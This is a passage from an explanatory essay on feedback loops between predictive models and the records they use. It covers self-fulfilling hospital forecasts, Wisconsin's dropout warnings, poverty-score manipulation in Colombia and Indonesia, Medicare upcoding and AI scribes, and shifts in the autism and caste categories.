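In the urn model, a patrol changes the records but not the amount of crime, whereas a hospital's forecast can change whether a patient lives. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two cases. In one, a model predicts that a patient will probably die, so doctors withdraw intensive treatment and she dies. In the other, a model predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, so a nurse visits him at home and he stays well. The first forecast looks right afterwards and the second looks wrong, although both may have been equally good when they were made.

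Doctors were making self-fulfilling forecasts long before they had predictive models. American guidelines recommend waiting at least 72 hours after a cardiac arrest before withdrawing life support from an unconscious patient because of expected brain damage. Jonathan Elmer and colleagues (2016) found that doctors had withdrawn it earlier in a third of the hospital deaths they studied. By comparing these patients with similar ones whose treatment continued, they estimated that 26 per cent would otherwise have survived. The estimate assumes that the records captured everything that led doctors to withdraw life support from some patients and not others, which is doubtful. But without such a comparison nobody could have spotted the mistaken forecasts, because all the patients whose life support was withdrawn early had died, as predicted.

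A model can make this worse while passing the usual tests. Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues showed how in *When Accurate Prediction Models Yield Harmful Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2025), with an example about radiotherapy for advanced cancer. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiation. Suppose a hospital has been treating everybody, and then buys a model and stops treating patients whose forecast risk of death is above 50 per cent. The numbers here are invented:

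| | Fast-growing tumour | Slow-growing tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Patients per year | 100 | 100 |
| Deaths when everyone gets radiotherapy | 60 | 30 |
| Model's forecast risk | 60% | 30% |
| Radiotherapy under the new policy | No | Yes |
| Deaths under the new policy | 80 | 30 |

Twenty more people die each year, yet the model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients, rises from 0.65 to 0.75. Withholding treatment has widened the gap between the patients who die and those who survive, so the model distinguishes them better. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that its model had improved.

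Checking *calibration* would reveal that something had changed. A model is calibrated if about 60 per cent of patients with a forecast risk of 60 per cent die, but here 80 per cent do. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, then using it has not changed the outcomes, so it did not help in deciding whom to treat. Models that improve outcomes lose calibration too, so a hospital that finds a mismatch still has to work out whether it has been saving people or harming them.

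Retraining on the records in the last row removes the warning sign, because the new model predicts a risk of 80 per cent for fast-growing tumours, which is correct as long as the hospital keeps withholding radiotherapy. This makes the case for withholding it look stronger than before.

With the readmission warning, retraining causes the opposite error, an underestimate of risk. Suppose 100 patients each have a 40 per cent risk of returning to hospital, and home visits halve that risk. Only 20 come back, and the other 80 look like false alarms. The next model therefore estimates the risk for such patients at 20 per cent. If the hospital sends nurses only to people above 30 per cent, the visits stop and 40 patients come back the following year. A third model, trained on that year's records, puts the risk back at 40 per cent, and the hospital resumes the visits. Whether such cycles settle down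 depends on how strongly outcomes respond to the model, which can be analysed mathematically.

### Retraining a hospital model on its own mistakes

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated how a model's predictions change its later training data over many rounds. They used records of 31,269 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, in which about 10 per cent of patients died. Whenever the model wrongly predicted that a patient would die and the doctor trusted it, they changed the patient's outcome in the new data from survival to death. If the model wrongly predicted survival, they changed nothing, because they assumed that a patient who died despite treatment would have died whatever the model predicted. They then retrained the model on the altered data and repeated the process.

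They tracked the *false positive rate*, the share of survivors who the model predicted would die, on separate records unaffected by the feedback. The rate started at 20 per cent and, in one experiment with 50 updates, kept rising while the AUC hardly moved. The model still ranked patients in roughly the right order of risk, but it predicted death for patients further and further down the ranking.

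Hospitals usually retrain models because medicine changes. Without feedback, updating models every year worked much better than training one on the first two years and leaving it alone. With feedback, the model left alone did better. Training only on the latest year, which other researchers had recommended because it adapts quickly, was among the worst ways to update. Keeping the original, unaffected records in the training data slowed the damage.

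Doctors who sometimes relied on their own judgement also slowed it, even if they made as many false predictions of death as the model did, because a patient was in danger only if both were wrong about her. The best remedy in the simulation was to delete every new case in which the model had predicted death, then retrain on the rest. This worked almost as well as deleting only the corrupted labels, which a real hospital cannot do because it doesn't know which ones they are.

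Adam and colleagues call this a worst-case analysis. Out of 1,000 patients, about 100 die and 900 survive. With a false positive rate of 20 per cent, the model wrongly predicts death for 180 of those 900. If doctors trust every prediction, deaths rise from 100 to 280 in the first round alone. A hospital would notice its death rate nearly tripling. The more realistic danger is a small effect in one group of patients, which could go unnoticed for years. The simulation does not estimate how often that happens.

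### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department used a model called the Dropout Early Warning System to estimate each middle-school student's chance of finishing high school on time. Schools were supposed to use the warnings to help at-risk students graduate on time, which would make the warnings wrong. The model used more than 40 features, including test scores, family income and race. Schools received lists that marked each student as low risk (green), moderate risk (yellow) or high risk (red), according to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023). The department advised schools to help high-risk students first but did not require it.

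Any feedback would have been slow because the state had to wait to see who graduated. The model for eighth-graders in 2020–21 was trained on children who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. The first eighth-graders with scores, those of 2013–14, could not have influenced a new model until about 2018.

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, obtained the scores and outcomes of about 215,000 students. The system ranked them fairly well. Almost 97 per cent of the green group graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent of the yellow and under 70 per cent of the red. But the forecasts were much too low. The error was too large to be caused mainly by successful warnings, which would also make forecasts too low because students who got help would do better than predicted. Among white students with a forecast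 of about 35 per cent, roughly 80 per cent graduated. Non-white students with the same graduation rate had forecasts nearer 60 per cent, so a school that helped students in order, starting with the lowest forecasts, would have reached them later.

To find out whether the red label changed anything, the researchers used a *regression discontinuity design*. For nearly all students, the system assigned red to those with a forecast below about 75.5 per cent and yellow to those just above it. A student at 75.4 per cent has much the same prospects as one at 75.6, so if more of those on the red side graduate, the label is the likely reason. If Y(red) and Y(yellow) are 1 when a student would graduate with that label and 0 otherwise, the effect is

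τ = E[Y(red) − Y(yellow) | forecast at the cut-off]

Perdomo and colleagues fitted a line to the graduation rates on each side of the cut-off and measured the gap between the two lines at that point. They included only the 1,888 students who were within one percentage point of the cut-off and whose districts logged in to the system at least once a year.

The red label raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). Moving from green to yellow raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). An effect of five points would be substantial, about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the data are compatible with no effect or a slight harm, which could occur if teachers expected less of children marked red. The design measures only the effect of the label at the cut-off.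 If a counsellor used the forecasts instead of the colours, students just either side of the cut-off would be treated alike, and the method would miss any help they both received.

A loop can be weak because nobody acts on the score. About a third of Wisconsin's districts did not log in during a typical year. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may also have lacked the guidance and resources to turn a high-risk forecast into effective help. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a large trial in which employment offices gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that recommended a programme for each jobseeker. The caseworkers mostly ignored it. At Georgia State University, by contrast, a six-year randomised trial combined data with advising, and graduation rose by 7 percentage points. The trial does not separate the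 effect of the predictions from that of the advisers.

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as class size and local income, then compared the 11 per cent of students that each model ranked as most at risk. The on-time graduation rate was 61 per cent in the full model's group and 68 per cent in the school-level model's group. For a test set of 40,000 students, about 1,700 students in the full model's group did not graduate on time, compared with 1,400 in the school-level model's group.

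The researchers consider this difference unimportant for deciding whom to help. If an intervention adds five points to anyone's chance of graduating, it does as much good for a group at 68 per cent as for one at 61. This assumes that both groups benefit equally, though a tutor might well achieve more with one than the other. The school-level model also misses struggling students in good schools. But it needs no personal data, and it can be used to identify remedies that an individual score cannot, such as smaller classes. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools accounted for a tenth of its dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that using data on whole schools was a "much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". He and his colleagues warn that this may not apply in places less segregated than Wisconsin or with a different geography.

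Wisconsin withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023. In a letter to school districts, the state's education department described this as a pause while it looked for tools that would better meet the needs of schools and students (Wisconsin DPI, 2023).

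## How people and officials change what gets recorded

In the Oakland simulation and the hospital examples, forecasts changed the records even if nobody outside the organisation knew how the model worked. People who know or can guess what a rule rewards may also try to get a particular result. Suppose a welfare office treats a television as a sign that a household is not poor. A family that owns one can say it has none, which changes the answer, or sell it, which changes the family's behaviour. A clerk can also leave the television off the form, which changes the entry without the family doing anything. In all three cases the file lists no television, but the file is accurate only if the family sold it.

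Answers about identity can bring benefits too, as when someone claims to belong to a caste with reserved university places.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, wrote in a 1975 discussion of monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control it. When governments tried to steer the economy by controlling one measure of money, banks and their customers found other ways to lend and borrow, and the measure no longer predicted what it used to. *Goodhart's law* originally described changes in behaviour like these, which didn't require any bank to report a false figure.

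In 1976 the American psychologist Donald Campbell made a broader claim, now known as *Campbell's law*. He wrote that the more officials use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort whatever it is supposed to monitor. The first half of the law describes false answers and entries, as in Campbell's example of police who responded to a crackdown on crime by recording offences as less serious. The second half describes changed behaviour, as when teachers drill pupils on the questions in a coming test.

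Neither law predicts how large the effect will be or which response to expect. Two studies of poverty scores, in Colombia and Indonesia, measured both.

### Colombia's poverty score

Governments in rich countries can check what people earn against tax records. In poorer countries most people work informally and have no such records, so many governments decide who is eligible for aid with a *proxy-means test*, a formula that estimates a household's poverty from visible assets and traits. Analysts usually build the formula from a survey that covered both possessions and spending, then apply it to a much larger census that covered only possessions and family members.

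Colombia began using such a test in the 1990s. Each family got a score from 0 (poorest) to 100, a weighted sum of its answers about utilities, housing, education, and household make-up and income. Urban families that scored 47 or below could get subsidised health insurance and, later, other benefits. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the scoring software, but municipalities ran the interviews and processed the answers.

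Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined about 18 million urban records from 1994 to 2003. Some time after July 1997, the national planning agency explained the scoring formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. Before 1998 there was no clear jump at the eligibility line of 47, but from then on far more people scored just below it than just above it, and the gap widened over the following years. Poverty varies gradually from household to household, so the number of households should not drop sharply at that line if the scores are accurate.

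To compare municipalities, Camacho and Conover measured the size of the cliff:

jump = (share of interviews up to 3 points below the line − share up to 3 points above it) / 3

If 12 per cent of a town's interviews fall in the lower band and 6 per cent in the upper one, the jump is (0.12 − 0.06) / 3 = 0.02. In a town where nobody has manipulated the scores, the jump should be close to zero.

They also recalculated each score from the recorded answers. Most matched, so the cheating had mainly been in the answers, not the final score. To find invented answers, they looked for families with the same results on all four parts of the score as another family interviewed in the same municipality and month. They then flagged the places and months where such matches were most common. This picked out about 415,000 people, of whom 97 per cent were below the line, compared with about 50 per cent in a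 national survey from 1993. Officials had recorded 91 per cent of the flagged people after 1997.

Some matching answers must be innocent, because poor families in similar housing can give similar answers. But one municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people in a single day, all with a score of 31, which is harder to explain. The people lived in different neighbourhoods, but their interviews had the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk.

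### Votes as the motive

Camacho and Conover explain the timing with a model of a mayor who wants votes. Let F be the share of people already below the line and p the share of the rest whose scores the mayor lowers. Let k be the electoral value of making people eligible, which is larger in a close race. In simplified form, lowering scores gains the mayor k(1 − F)p and costs cp²/2, where c reflects the difficulty and risk of cheating. The difference is largest when one more unit of cheating gains as much as it costs:

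k(1 − F) = cp, so p = k(1 − F)/c

Learning the formula makes c smaller, because officials can then pick answers that give an eligible score, and so p rises. Before 1997, mayors could win votes more easily by having more people interviewed, because many people believed that an interview was enough to get benefits. The number of interviews rose sharply around elections, which was strategic but not necessarily corrupt.

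The model also predicts more cheating where elections are closer. In the data, the jump in the six months before an election was 0.18 standard deviations larger in municipalities where the previous mayoral race had been closer by one standard deviation. There was no such link outside those months, which makes it less likely that competitive municipalities simply kept worse records. The jump was slightly smaller where there were more community organisations or newspaper readers. Colombian mayors could not serve consecutive terms, but they could still help their party or run for another office.

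Camacho and Conover tested several innocent explanations for the cliff. To check whether the formula itself produced it, they worked through the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers and found no jump at 47. Colombia's 1999 recession could have made more people poor, but when they applied the formula to separate household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, the scores formed a smooth curve each time. It is also unlikely that the cliff appeared because officials got better at finding poor neighbourhoods, since the mix of neighbourhoods they visited stayed fairly constant and better targeting would have moved the whole curve to the left without putting a cliff at 47.

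By a rough calculation, three million people had their scores changed, in a country of about 40 million. Some of them may have been poor in ways the formula missed, in which case the cheating helped people who needed it. Camacho and Conover raise this possibility but think favours for political supporters probably wasted money.

### Indonesia's missing televisions

Most of the Colombian evidence concerns officials. *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) tests how ordinary households respond, and whether they change what they own or only what they say they own. The window tax in England and Scotland used windows as a measure of wealth, which led people to board them up. If a modern poverty score similarly discouraged people from buying livestock or installing a toilet, it could make them poorer or less healthy.

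In 2015, Indonesia's government sent interviewers to 25 million households to decide who would qualify for aid. Researchers arranged for the interviews to include two extra questions, whose topics varied at random among the country's 34 provinces. The first asked about either flat-screen televisions or the number of rooms in the house, and the second asked about either active SIM cards or a modern toilet. The government did not use the answers to these questions to choose who got aid, but households could not have known that.

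About six months later, a separate national survey asked some 290,000 households about all four items. In the provinces where the census had asked about televisions, the share of households that reported owning one was 1.7 percentage points lower. This is a drop of about 15 per cent, since only about 11 per cent of households overall reported owning one. The government did not use this survey to allocate aid, so people seem to have kept giving the same answer even where it could not help them. The other three questions made no detectable difference.

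To find out whether people had actually given up televisions, Banerjee and colleagues obtained sales figures from a market research firm that covered 85 to 90 per cent of the market. Sales had not fallen in the provinces with the television question. This matters because a household that already owns a television can deny it at once, whereas lower sales reduce the number of televisions only slowly. To reduce ownership by 15 per cent within six months, sales would have had to fall by 61 per cent, or 0.95 on the logarithmic scale the researchers used. Their preferred estimate ruled out a fall of more than about 0.04:

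0.04 / 0.95 ≈ 4 per cent

Lower sales could therefore explain at most 4 per cent of the decline, and the rest was due to reporting. Sales figures don't include televisions that families gave to relatives, but giving on such a scale would probably have affected the market for new ones.

A year after the first survey, the difference in reported televisions had disappeared. The study does not establish why. People may have forgotten the question, or stopped worrying that a survey could affect their benefits.

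### Why a long, secret formula may help

Indonesian households could see which questions the census asked but not how much each answer counted. The formula used 34 kinds of assets and housing characteristics, and a longer list can make each lie less useful. Suppose a family scores 10 points above the cutoff on a 100-point scale. If four items count equally, each is worth 25 points, and hiding one puts the family below the cutoff. If 34 items count equally, each is worth about 3 points, so the family has to hide four, without knowing whether four will be enough.

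Real formulas don't weight items equally. Banerjee and colleagues estimated that, if the government had used the television question, denying ownership would have raised many owners' chance of qualifying by 12 percentage points. For the other three items, the increase was between 3.5 and 7 points. Households may have guessed that the television counted more, because a flat-screen television was a fairly rare sign of wealth. A television is also easier to hide than a room or a toilet.

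Colombia's experience suggests that secrecy matters for officials too. Officials there already had the scoring software and could perhaps have found eligible answers by trial and error, but the sharp drop in the number of scores at the eligibility cutoff appeared only after they received the formula. When Colombia began a new census of the poor in 2003, it changed the questionnaire and kept the new formula secret. Camacho and Conover cite a later study that still found individuals manipulating their answers.

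Neither case isolates the effect of secrecy, because no Indonesian province had a public formula for comparison, and Colombia changed its questions and formula together. Secrecy also makes it harder for a family to spot a mistake in how its score was calculated, much as Rotterdam's claimants could not tell whether the model had flagged them. Researchers have designed scoring rules that are meant to resist manipulation even when people know them.

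### Diagnoses that raise payments

A poverty score has an eligibility line, so cheating can leave a visible cliff in the data. American health insurance for older people has no such line, because almost any extra diagnosis can bring in more money. Members of Medicare, the federal programme, can choose between traditional Medicare, which pays for each service, and a private plan under Medicare Advantage. The government pays the private insurer an amount for each member that depends on how ill the member's records suggest they are. Enache and Rose (2026), in *Time-to-Event Estimation with Unreliably Reported Events in Medicare Health Plan Payment*, describe the formula as a linear regression. Leaving out some details, it is:

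risk score = demographic part + Σ bₖdₖ

Here dₖ is 1 if the member's records contain diagnosis category k and 0 otherwise, and bₖ is the weight of that category. All 115 categories have positive weights. Some categories are grades of a single disease, such as mild, moderate and severe dementia, and the insurer is paid for only one of them. The insurer gets more money by recording a disease that was missing from the file or a more severe grade, and keeps it whatever care the patient receives. *Upcoding* means recording more diagnoses, or more severe ones, than is accurate.

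*Upcoding* (Geruso and Layton, 2020) measures how much private plans upcode by tracking the average risk score of whole counties as the plans gain members. Comparing average scores in private plans and traditional Medicare would not isolate upcoding, because private plans may attract healthier or sicker people. Moving people from one kind of insurance to the other does not change how ill the county is, so the rise in its average score reflects how much the plans add. Suppose everyone would have a score of 1.00 in traditional Medicare, and private plans add 10 per cent. The county's average is 1.02 with 20 per cent of people in private plans, and 1.04 with 40 per cent.

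Geruso and Layton estimated that people in private Medicare plans had risk scores 6 to 16 per cent higher than they would have had in traditional Medicare. The difference was larger when insurers and doctors were more closely integrated. They calculated that this cost the public billions of dollars. Enache and Rose cite estimates of tens of billions of dollars a year, and note that the Department of Justice has accused most major Medicare Advantage insurers of billing fraud at least once in recent years.

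Part of the difference comes from missing diagnoses in traditional Medicare, whose doctors usually gain little by recording every condition. Enache and Rose estimate this shortfall with conditions that should not disappear from one year to the next. If 85 per cent of people with such a diagnosis last year have it again this year, the shortfall is 15 per cent. With h such conditions, and qₖ as the share of people who keep diagnosis k, it is:

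ε = 1 − (1/h) × Σ qₖ

The method adds ε to traditional Medicare's rate of new diagnoses before comparing it with the rate in private plans. In a test on simulated data, it found the upcoding that the researchers had put in. They had to simulate upcoding because researchers have no individual records that mark which diagnoses are false. Without such records, nobody can simply train a model to recognise upcoding in Medicare's files.

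Upcoding also affects the payment formula, which can then underpay plans that record diagnoses accurately. Suppose 100 of a plan's 1,000 members have a disease that adds $3,000 a year to the cost of their care, and the plan records it for 150. At $3,000 a diagnosis, the government pays $150,000 too much. If it retrained the formula on this plan's records, the 150 people with the code would have average extra costs of $2,000, and the total payment would be right again. But a second plan that accurately recorded the disease for 100 patients would then get $200,000 for care that costs $300,000.

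Medicare fits the formula to traditional Medicare's data and reduces all private plans' scores by the same percentage. This uniform reduction leaves plans that code accurately worse off than plans that don't.

### AI tools that write and code the notes

Many clinicians now use AI "scribes", which listen to appointments and draft the notes. Other tools read the notes and suggest or assign billing codes. *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, cites an American Medical Association survey in which the share of clinicians using AI for either purpose rose from 21 per cent in 2024 to 28 per cent in 2026.

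Records become fuller when clinicians use scribes. In *Policy brief*, Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025) give the example of a Texas cancer practice where the average number of diagnoses per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1. At a Virginia health system, diagnoses that affect Medicare Advantage payments rose by 14 per cent per visit, though this figure comes from the company that sold the scribe. Dai and colleagues stress that such increases need not be upcoding. Busy doctors often leave out long-standing conditions, so a fuller note may be more accurate.

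An independent comparison at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), found smaller changes in billing. Doctors who used AI scribes billed 1.81 more units of work a week than those who did not, UCSF reported. This was a rise of about 5.8 per cent, while visits rose by 2.8 per cent, so billing per visit rose by roughly 3 per cent. Insurers did not reject more of these doctors' claims. The researchers could not tell whether the doctors had provided more care or recorded it more fully, according to *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs* in Becker's Physician Leadership.

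Insurers blame AI for some of their rising costs. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents health insurers, says that at the hospitals where diagnoses of anaemia after childbirth rose fastest, many of the patients diagnosed never received the expected treatment, such as a blood transfusion. It estimates that aggressive AI-enabled coding may account for about $2.3 billion in spending nationwide. The missing transfusions suggest that some of the diagnoses were unwarranted, but doctors treat milder anaemia with iron, so a diagnosis without a transfusion may still be correct. The American Hospital Association calls insurers' accusations about AI "unsubstantiated" in its *Fact Sheet* (2026).

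Insurers and healthcare providers both have money at stake. According to Axios' *Future of Health Care*, those in a working group run by the Peterson Health Technology Institute, a non-profit that evaluates health technology, agreed that coding had become more intensive, particularly in 2025 as scribes spread. But they lack a way to separate better notes from inflated ones. GAO found few independent studies of accuracy, and some tools do not keep the recordings that a hospital would need to check a note against what the patient said.

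Insurers also change codes. Dai and colleagues report that in October 2025 Cigna began automatically lowering many claims for complex visits by one level unless the notes clearly supported the higher one. If a scribe raises the recorded complexity of a visit, the insurer's software may lower it again, and a researcher who trains a model on paid claims would see only the final code.

### Living people in the death file

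The clerks and insurers in these cases changed records to get money or votes, but American officials have also falsified records to influence what the people listed in them do. In April 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Trump administration was moving to classify more than 6,000 living immigrants as dead in Social Security's records to pressure them to leave the country. The immigrants had obtained their Social Security numbers legally.

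Social Security keeps a file of deaths so that government agencies and banks can stop payments and prevent fraud. A false entry can therefore cut a living person off from wages, bank accounts, credit and benefits. *Juking the stats, Infrastructural Violence and State Based Database Vandalism* (Tracey, 2025) reports that officials took the Social Security numbers of immigrants who had registered through CBP One, a government app for people seeking entry at the border, and marked the people with those numbers as dead. The blog post condemns the policy.

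Tracey compares this to "juking the stats", a phrase from the television series *The Wire* for police recording violent crimes as lesser ones. Those police want to improve their figures, whereas officials used the death entries because of how other organisations respond when a number is listed as a dead person's. The Associated Press reported the policy as it was starting, so it could not say how many people left as a result.

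More than 6,000 false death records would hardly change national mortality figures, since about three million Americans die each year. They could matter much more for a model that predicts deaths among recent immigrants, because many of them are young and few would normally die in any one year.

### What a model learns from altered records

A model may be unable to distinguish the three responses. Consider an invented district of 1,000 households, of which 200 own a television. Among the owners 10 per cent are poor, and among the others 50 per cent, so there are 20 + 400 = 420 poor households. A model trained on these records learns the two percentages. Then 50 owners who are not poor lose their television from the records, in one of three ways:

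| | Households that own a television | Households recorded with one | Poor households | Model's estimate of poor households |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody responds | 200 | 200 | 420 | 420 |
| 50 owners deny having one | 200 | 150 | 420 | 440 |
| 50 owners sell theirs | 150 | 150 | 420 | 440 |
| Officials delete 50 from the records | 200 | 150 | 420 | 440 |

The model repeats the mistake because its only input is the recorded column. Retraining corrects the predicted number of poor households. Of the 850 households now recorded without a television, 400 are poor, so the new model estimates their risk at 47 per cent instead of 50. But it still cannot distinguish the 50 misrecorded households from the rest. If the district fills 400 places in an aid programme by drawing at random from households recorded without a television, about 188 places go to poor families, compared with 200 before.

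Researchers can use other data to tell which response occurred. If people only change their answers, an independent measure such as sales will stay the same, as it did in Indonesia. If they change their behaviour, that measure will change too. If officials alter the entries, the changes are likely to cluster by office, supervisor or date. A model that uses municipality as a feature could then overestimate poverty where officials cheated, such as in Colombian municipalities with close elections.

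Of the three responses, only changed behaviour can leave the model's forecasts correct. Selling a television does not make a family poor, so not owning one becomes a weaker sign of poverty. But if a programme rewards school attendance, and children who attend more also learn more, a model that predicts better results for them may still be right, because attendance helped to produce those results.

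Altered labels are harder to notice than altered features. A model trained to predict eligibility from Colombia's later records would reproduce officials' decisions about whose answers to change. Testing it on other records from the same files would not expose the problem, because officials had altered those too. Camacho and Conover needed separate household surveys, in which nobody's benefits depended on the answers, to check whether poverty had really increased.

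## How people take on, refuse or remake a category

A looping effect, in Hacking's full sense, occurs when people come to understand themselves through a category, and what they do as a result leads someone to change it. A family that hides its television from an interviewer does not meet this definition, because neither the family's view of itself nor the welfare office's definition of poverty changes.

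Khalidi (2009), in *Interactive Kinds*, divides the interaction between a category and the people it classifies into five stages. First, someone introduces a concept and a label. Second, experts or officials apply the label to people and treat them accordingly. Third, some of these people come to identify with the label, knowingly or not. Fourth, they acquire new characteristics. Fifth, the experts revise the concept or their beliefs about it. People may also reject the label. Someone classed as a child abuser, for example, may change his behaviour so that the label no longer fits.

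### Autism

The psychiatrist Leo Kanner described "infantile autism" in 1943. His definition was narrow, and an early count in London found 4.5 autistic children in 10,000, according to Hacking. American health officials put the 2022 figure at one in 31 eight-year-olds, or more than 300 in 10,000.

Schools were responsible for part of the rise in recorded autism. In 1990 Congress made autism a separate category in special education law, so schools could record it as the reason a child received services. Paul Shattuck's *The Contribution of Diagnostic Substitution to the Growing Administrative Prevalence of Autism* (2006) reports that schools recorded 0.6 children per 1,000 as autistic in 1994 and 3.1 per 1,000 in 2003. Over the same period, the number recorded under "mental retardation", then the official term for intellectual disability, fell by 2.8 per 1,000, and the number with learning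 disabilities fell by 8.3 per 1,000. States with larger rises in autism tended to have larger falls in the other two categories.

Marissa King and Peter Bearman (2009) used individual files from California's disability services, because state totals cannot show that a particular child moved from one category to another. They attributed about a quarter of the growth in the autism caseload to people already diagnosed with mental retardation.

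As the autism category widened, it began to include people who could write about it. Hacking thinks a few people with the traits of "high-functioning" autism surely existed in 1950, but nobody could yet live as a high-functioning autistic person. The first people to do so had to be diagnosed as children and then learn enough language and social skill to seem to recover. Undiagnosed adults could then recognise similar difficulties in themselves, and the group grew quickly.

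Some of these adults rejected the experts' description. In a 1993 essay, *Don't Mourn for Us*, the autistic activist Jim Sinclair told parents that autism was "a way of being" and could not be separated from the child. The London Review of Books essay mentions people who talked of an "autism liberation front" and wanted others to stop trying to make them normal. In 2006 activists founded the Autistic Self Advocacy Network, which lobbied the psychiatrists revising the American diagnostic manual.

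The new manual, the DSM-5 (2013), merged autism, Asperger's syndrome and a third diagnosis into "autism spectrum disorder". It also let clinicians count symptoms from a person's past, and noted that adults may mask their difficulties with learned strategies. Steven Kapp and Ari Ne'eman, who took part in the lobbying, describe it in *Lobbying Autism's Diagnostic Revision in the DSM-5* (2020). If their account is right, people with the diagnosis helped to rewrite its criteria.

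Psychiatrists had good reason to merge the three diagnoses whether or not anyone lobbied them. Catherine Lord and colleagues (2012) compared 12 university clinics and found that which of the three a child received depended heavily on the clinic, even though the children's test scores were similar. The activists more plausibly influenced the passage on masking, which describes something that a clinician may not see and the patient has to report.

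Researchers can more easily estimate how much of the rise in autism diagnoses came from changes in recording. Denmark adopted broader diagnostic criteria in 1994, and its registers began to include outpatients in 1995. Stefan Hansen, Diana Schendel and Erik Parner (2015) estimated that these two changes explained 60 per cent of the rise among children born between 1980 and 1991 (95 per cent confidence interval: 33 to 87 per cent). The rest could reflect greater awareness, a real increase in autism, or both.

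Some parents and researchers now want to divide the category again. In 2021 a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* proposed the term "profound autism" for people who need constant access to a carer and have very little language or a severe intellectual disability. The commission worried that research and public attention had moved away from these people. The Autistic Self Advocacy Network opposes the term.

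Changes in who seeks a diagnosis are harder for someone training a model to handle than an ordinary change of code. An analyst can recode "Asperger's" in a 2005 file as "autism spectrum disorder". But some people in a 2020 file sought a diagnosis because they had read what other autistic people wrote, and the analyst can't identify by recoding who would have done so in 2005.

### Caste in the Indian census

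British officials began recording caste across India in the census of 1871–72. For the 1901 census, Commissioner Herbert Risley told his staff to rank castes by "social precedence", the order in which local opinion placed them. Caste associations responded by petitioning for higher positions and more dignified names. L. S. S. O'Malley, who ran the 1911 census in Bengal, reported that the petitions he received weighed one and a half maunds, or about 56 kilograms. He wrote that many people there believed the purpose of the census was "to fix the relative status of different castes".

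Some campaigns succeeded. In eastern Bengal, a large group of cultivators and boatmen rejected the insulting name "Chandal" and called themselves Namasudras. The 1901 census listed them under the new name with the old one in brackets, and the 1911 census used the new name alone. By then they had also built a political movement around the name. Sekhar Bandyopadhyay tells their story in *Caste, Protest and Identity in Colonial India* (1997).

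Historians disagree about how much of modern caste the British created. Nicholas Dirks gives colonial rule a large role in *Castes of Mind* (2001), while Susan Bayly, in *Caste, Society and Politics in India* (1999), puts more weight on changes that began under earlier Indian rulers. The petitions show that people cared about their official rank, but they don't show whether people cared less about rank before the British recorded it.

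A land law in Punjab provides a better test of cause and effect. Officials there feared moneylenders were taking over peasants' land. From 1901, the Punjab Alienation of Land Act restricted land sales from members of listed "agricultural tribes" to anyone outside the list. The government drew up the lists by district, so a man whose caste was missing from his district's list now had a reason to report a different caste.

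Guilhem Cassan used this in *Identity-Based Policies and Identity Manipulation* (2015). He compared how the recorded size of listed and unlisted castes changed between censuses before and after the law. The basic calculation is a *difference-in-differences*:

effect = (growth of listed castes) − (growth of unlisted castes)

In an invented example, the listed and unlisted castes grow at the same rate before the law. After it, the listed castes grow by 2 per cent and the unlisted ones shrink by 3 per cent, so the estimated effect is 5 percentage points. In the real censuses, the listed castes also gained members relative to the others, and Cassan concludes that people changed the caste they reported.

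The comparison is valid only if the two groups would have kept growing at similar rates without the law. Plague killed about two million people in Punjab in the decade after the law, and if it had killed more moneylenders than farmers, the figures would look much the same. Differences between district lists help, because a caste's nature or occupation cannot easily explain why it grew only where the law favoured it.

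Cassan's result concerns what people told the census, so it may be closer to the strategic answers about televisions than to a change in identity. A family could report a listed caste to buy land and still marry its children within its old caste. Its grandchildren might grow up believing they belonged to the listed caste, but census totals cannot show whether they did.

Since independence, groups in India have often had an incentive to claim lower status, because the country reserves university places and government jobs for groups it classes as disadvantaged. Around 1900, leaders of the Marathas, a large group in western India, insisted that Marathas were Kshatriyas, or warriors. Many Marathas now want certificates stating that they are Kunbis, a farming caste that qualifies for reserved places. In 2025 the state of Maharashtra agreed to accept records from the old princely state of Hyderabad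 as evidence.

India last published a full count of castes from its 1931 census. In April 2025 the government decided to count them again. It scheduled a listing of houses for April to September 2026 and the main count, which includes the caste question, for February 2027, or autumn 2026 in some snowbound regions.

Coding the answers will be difficult. The 1931 census recorded 4,147 castes. A separate government survey in 2011 collected more than 4.6 million different names, because people also gave surnames, clans and variant spellings. The government never published the caste results. Whoever decides which of the new answers count as the same caste will partly determine how large each caste is.

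### "Hispanic"

In the 1960s, Mexican Americans in the Southwest, Puerto Ricans in New York and Cubans in Miami had separate organisations and mostly separate political aims. The sociologist G. Cristina Mora explains in *Making Hispanics* (2014) how officials, activists and broadcasters brought them together under one category.

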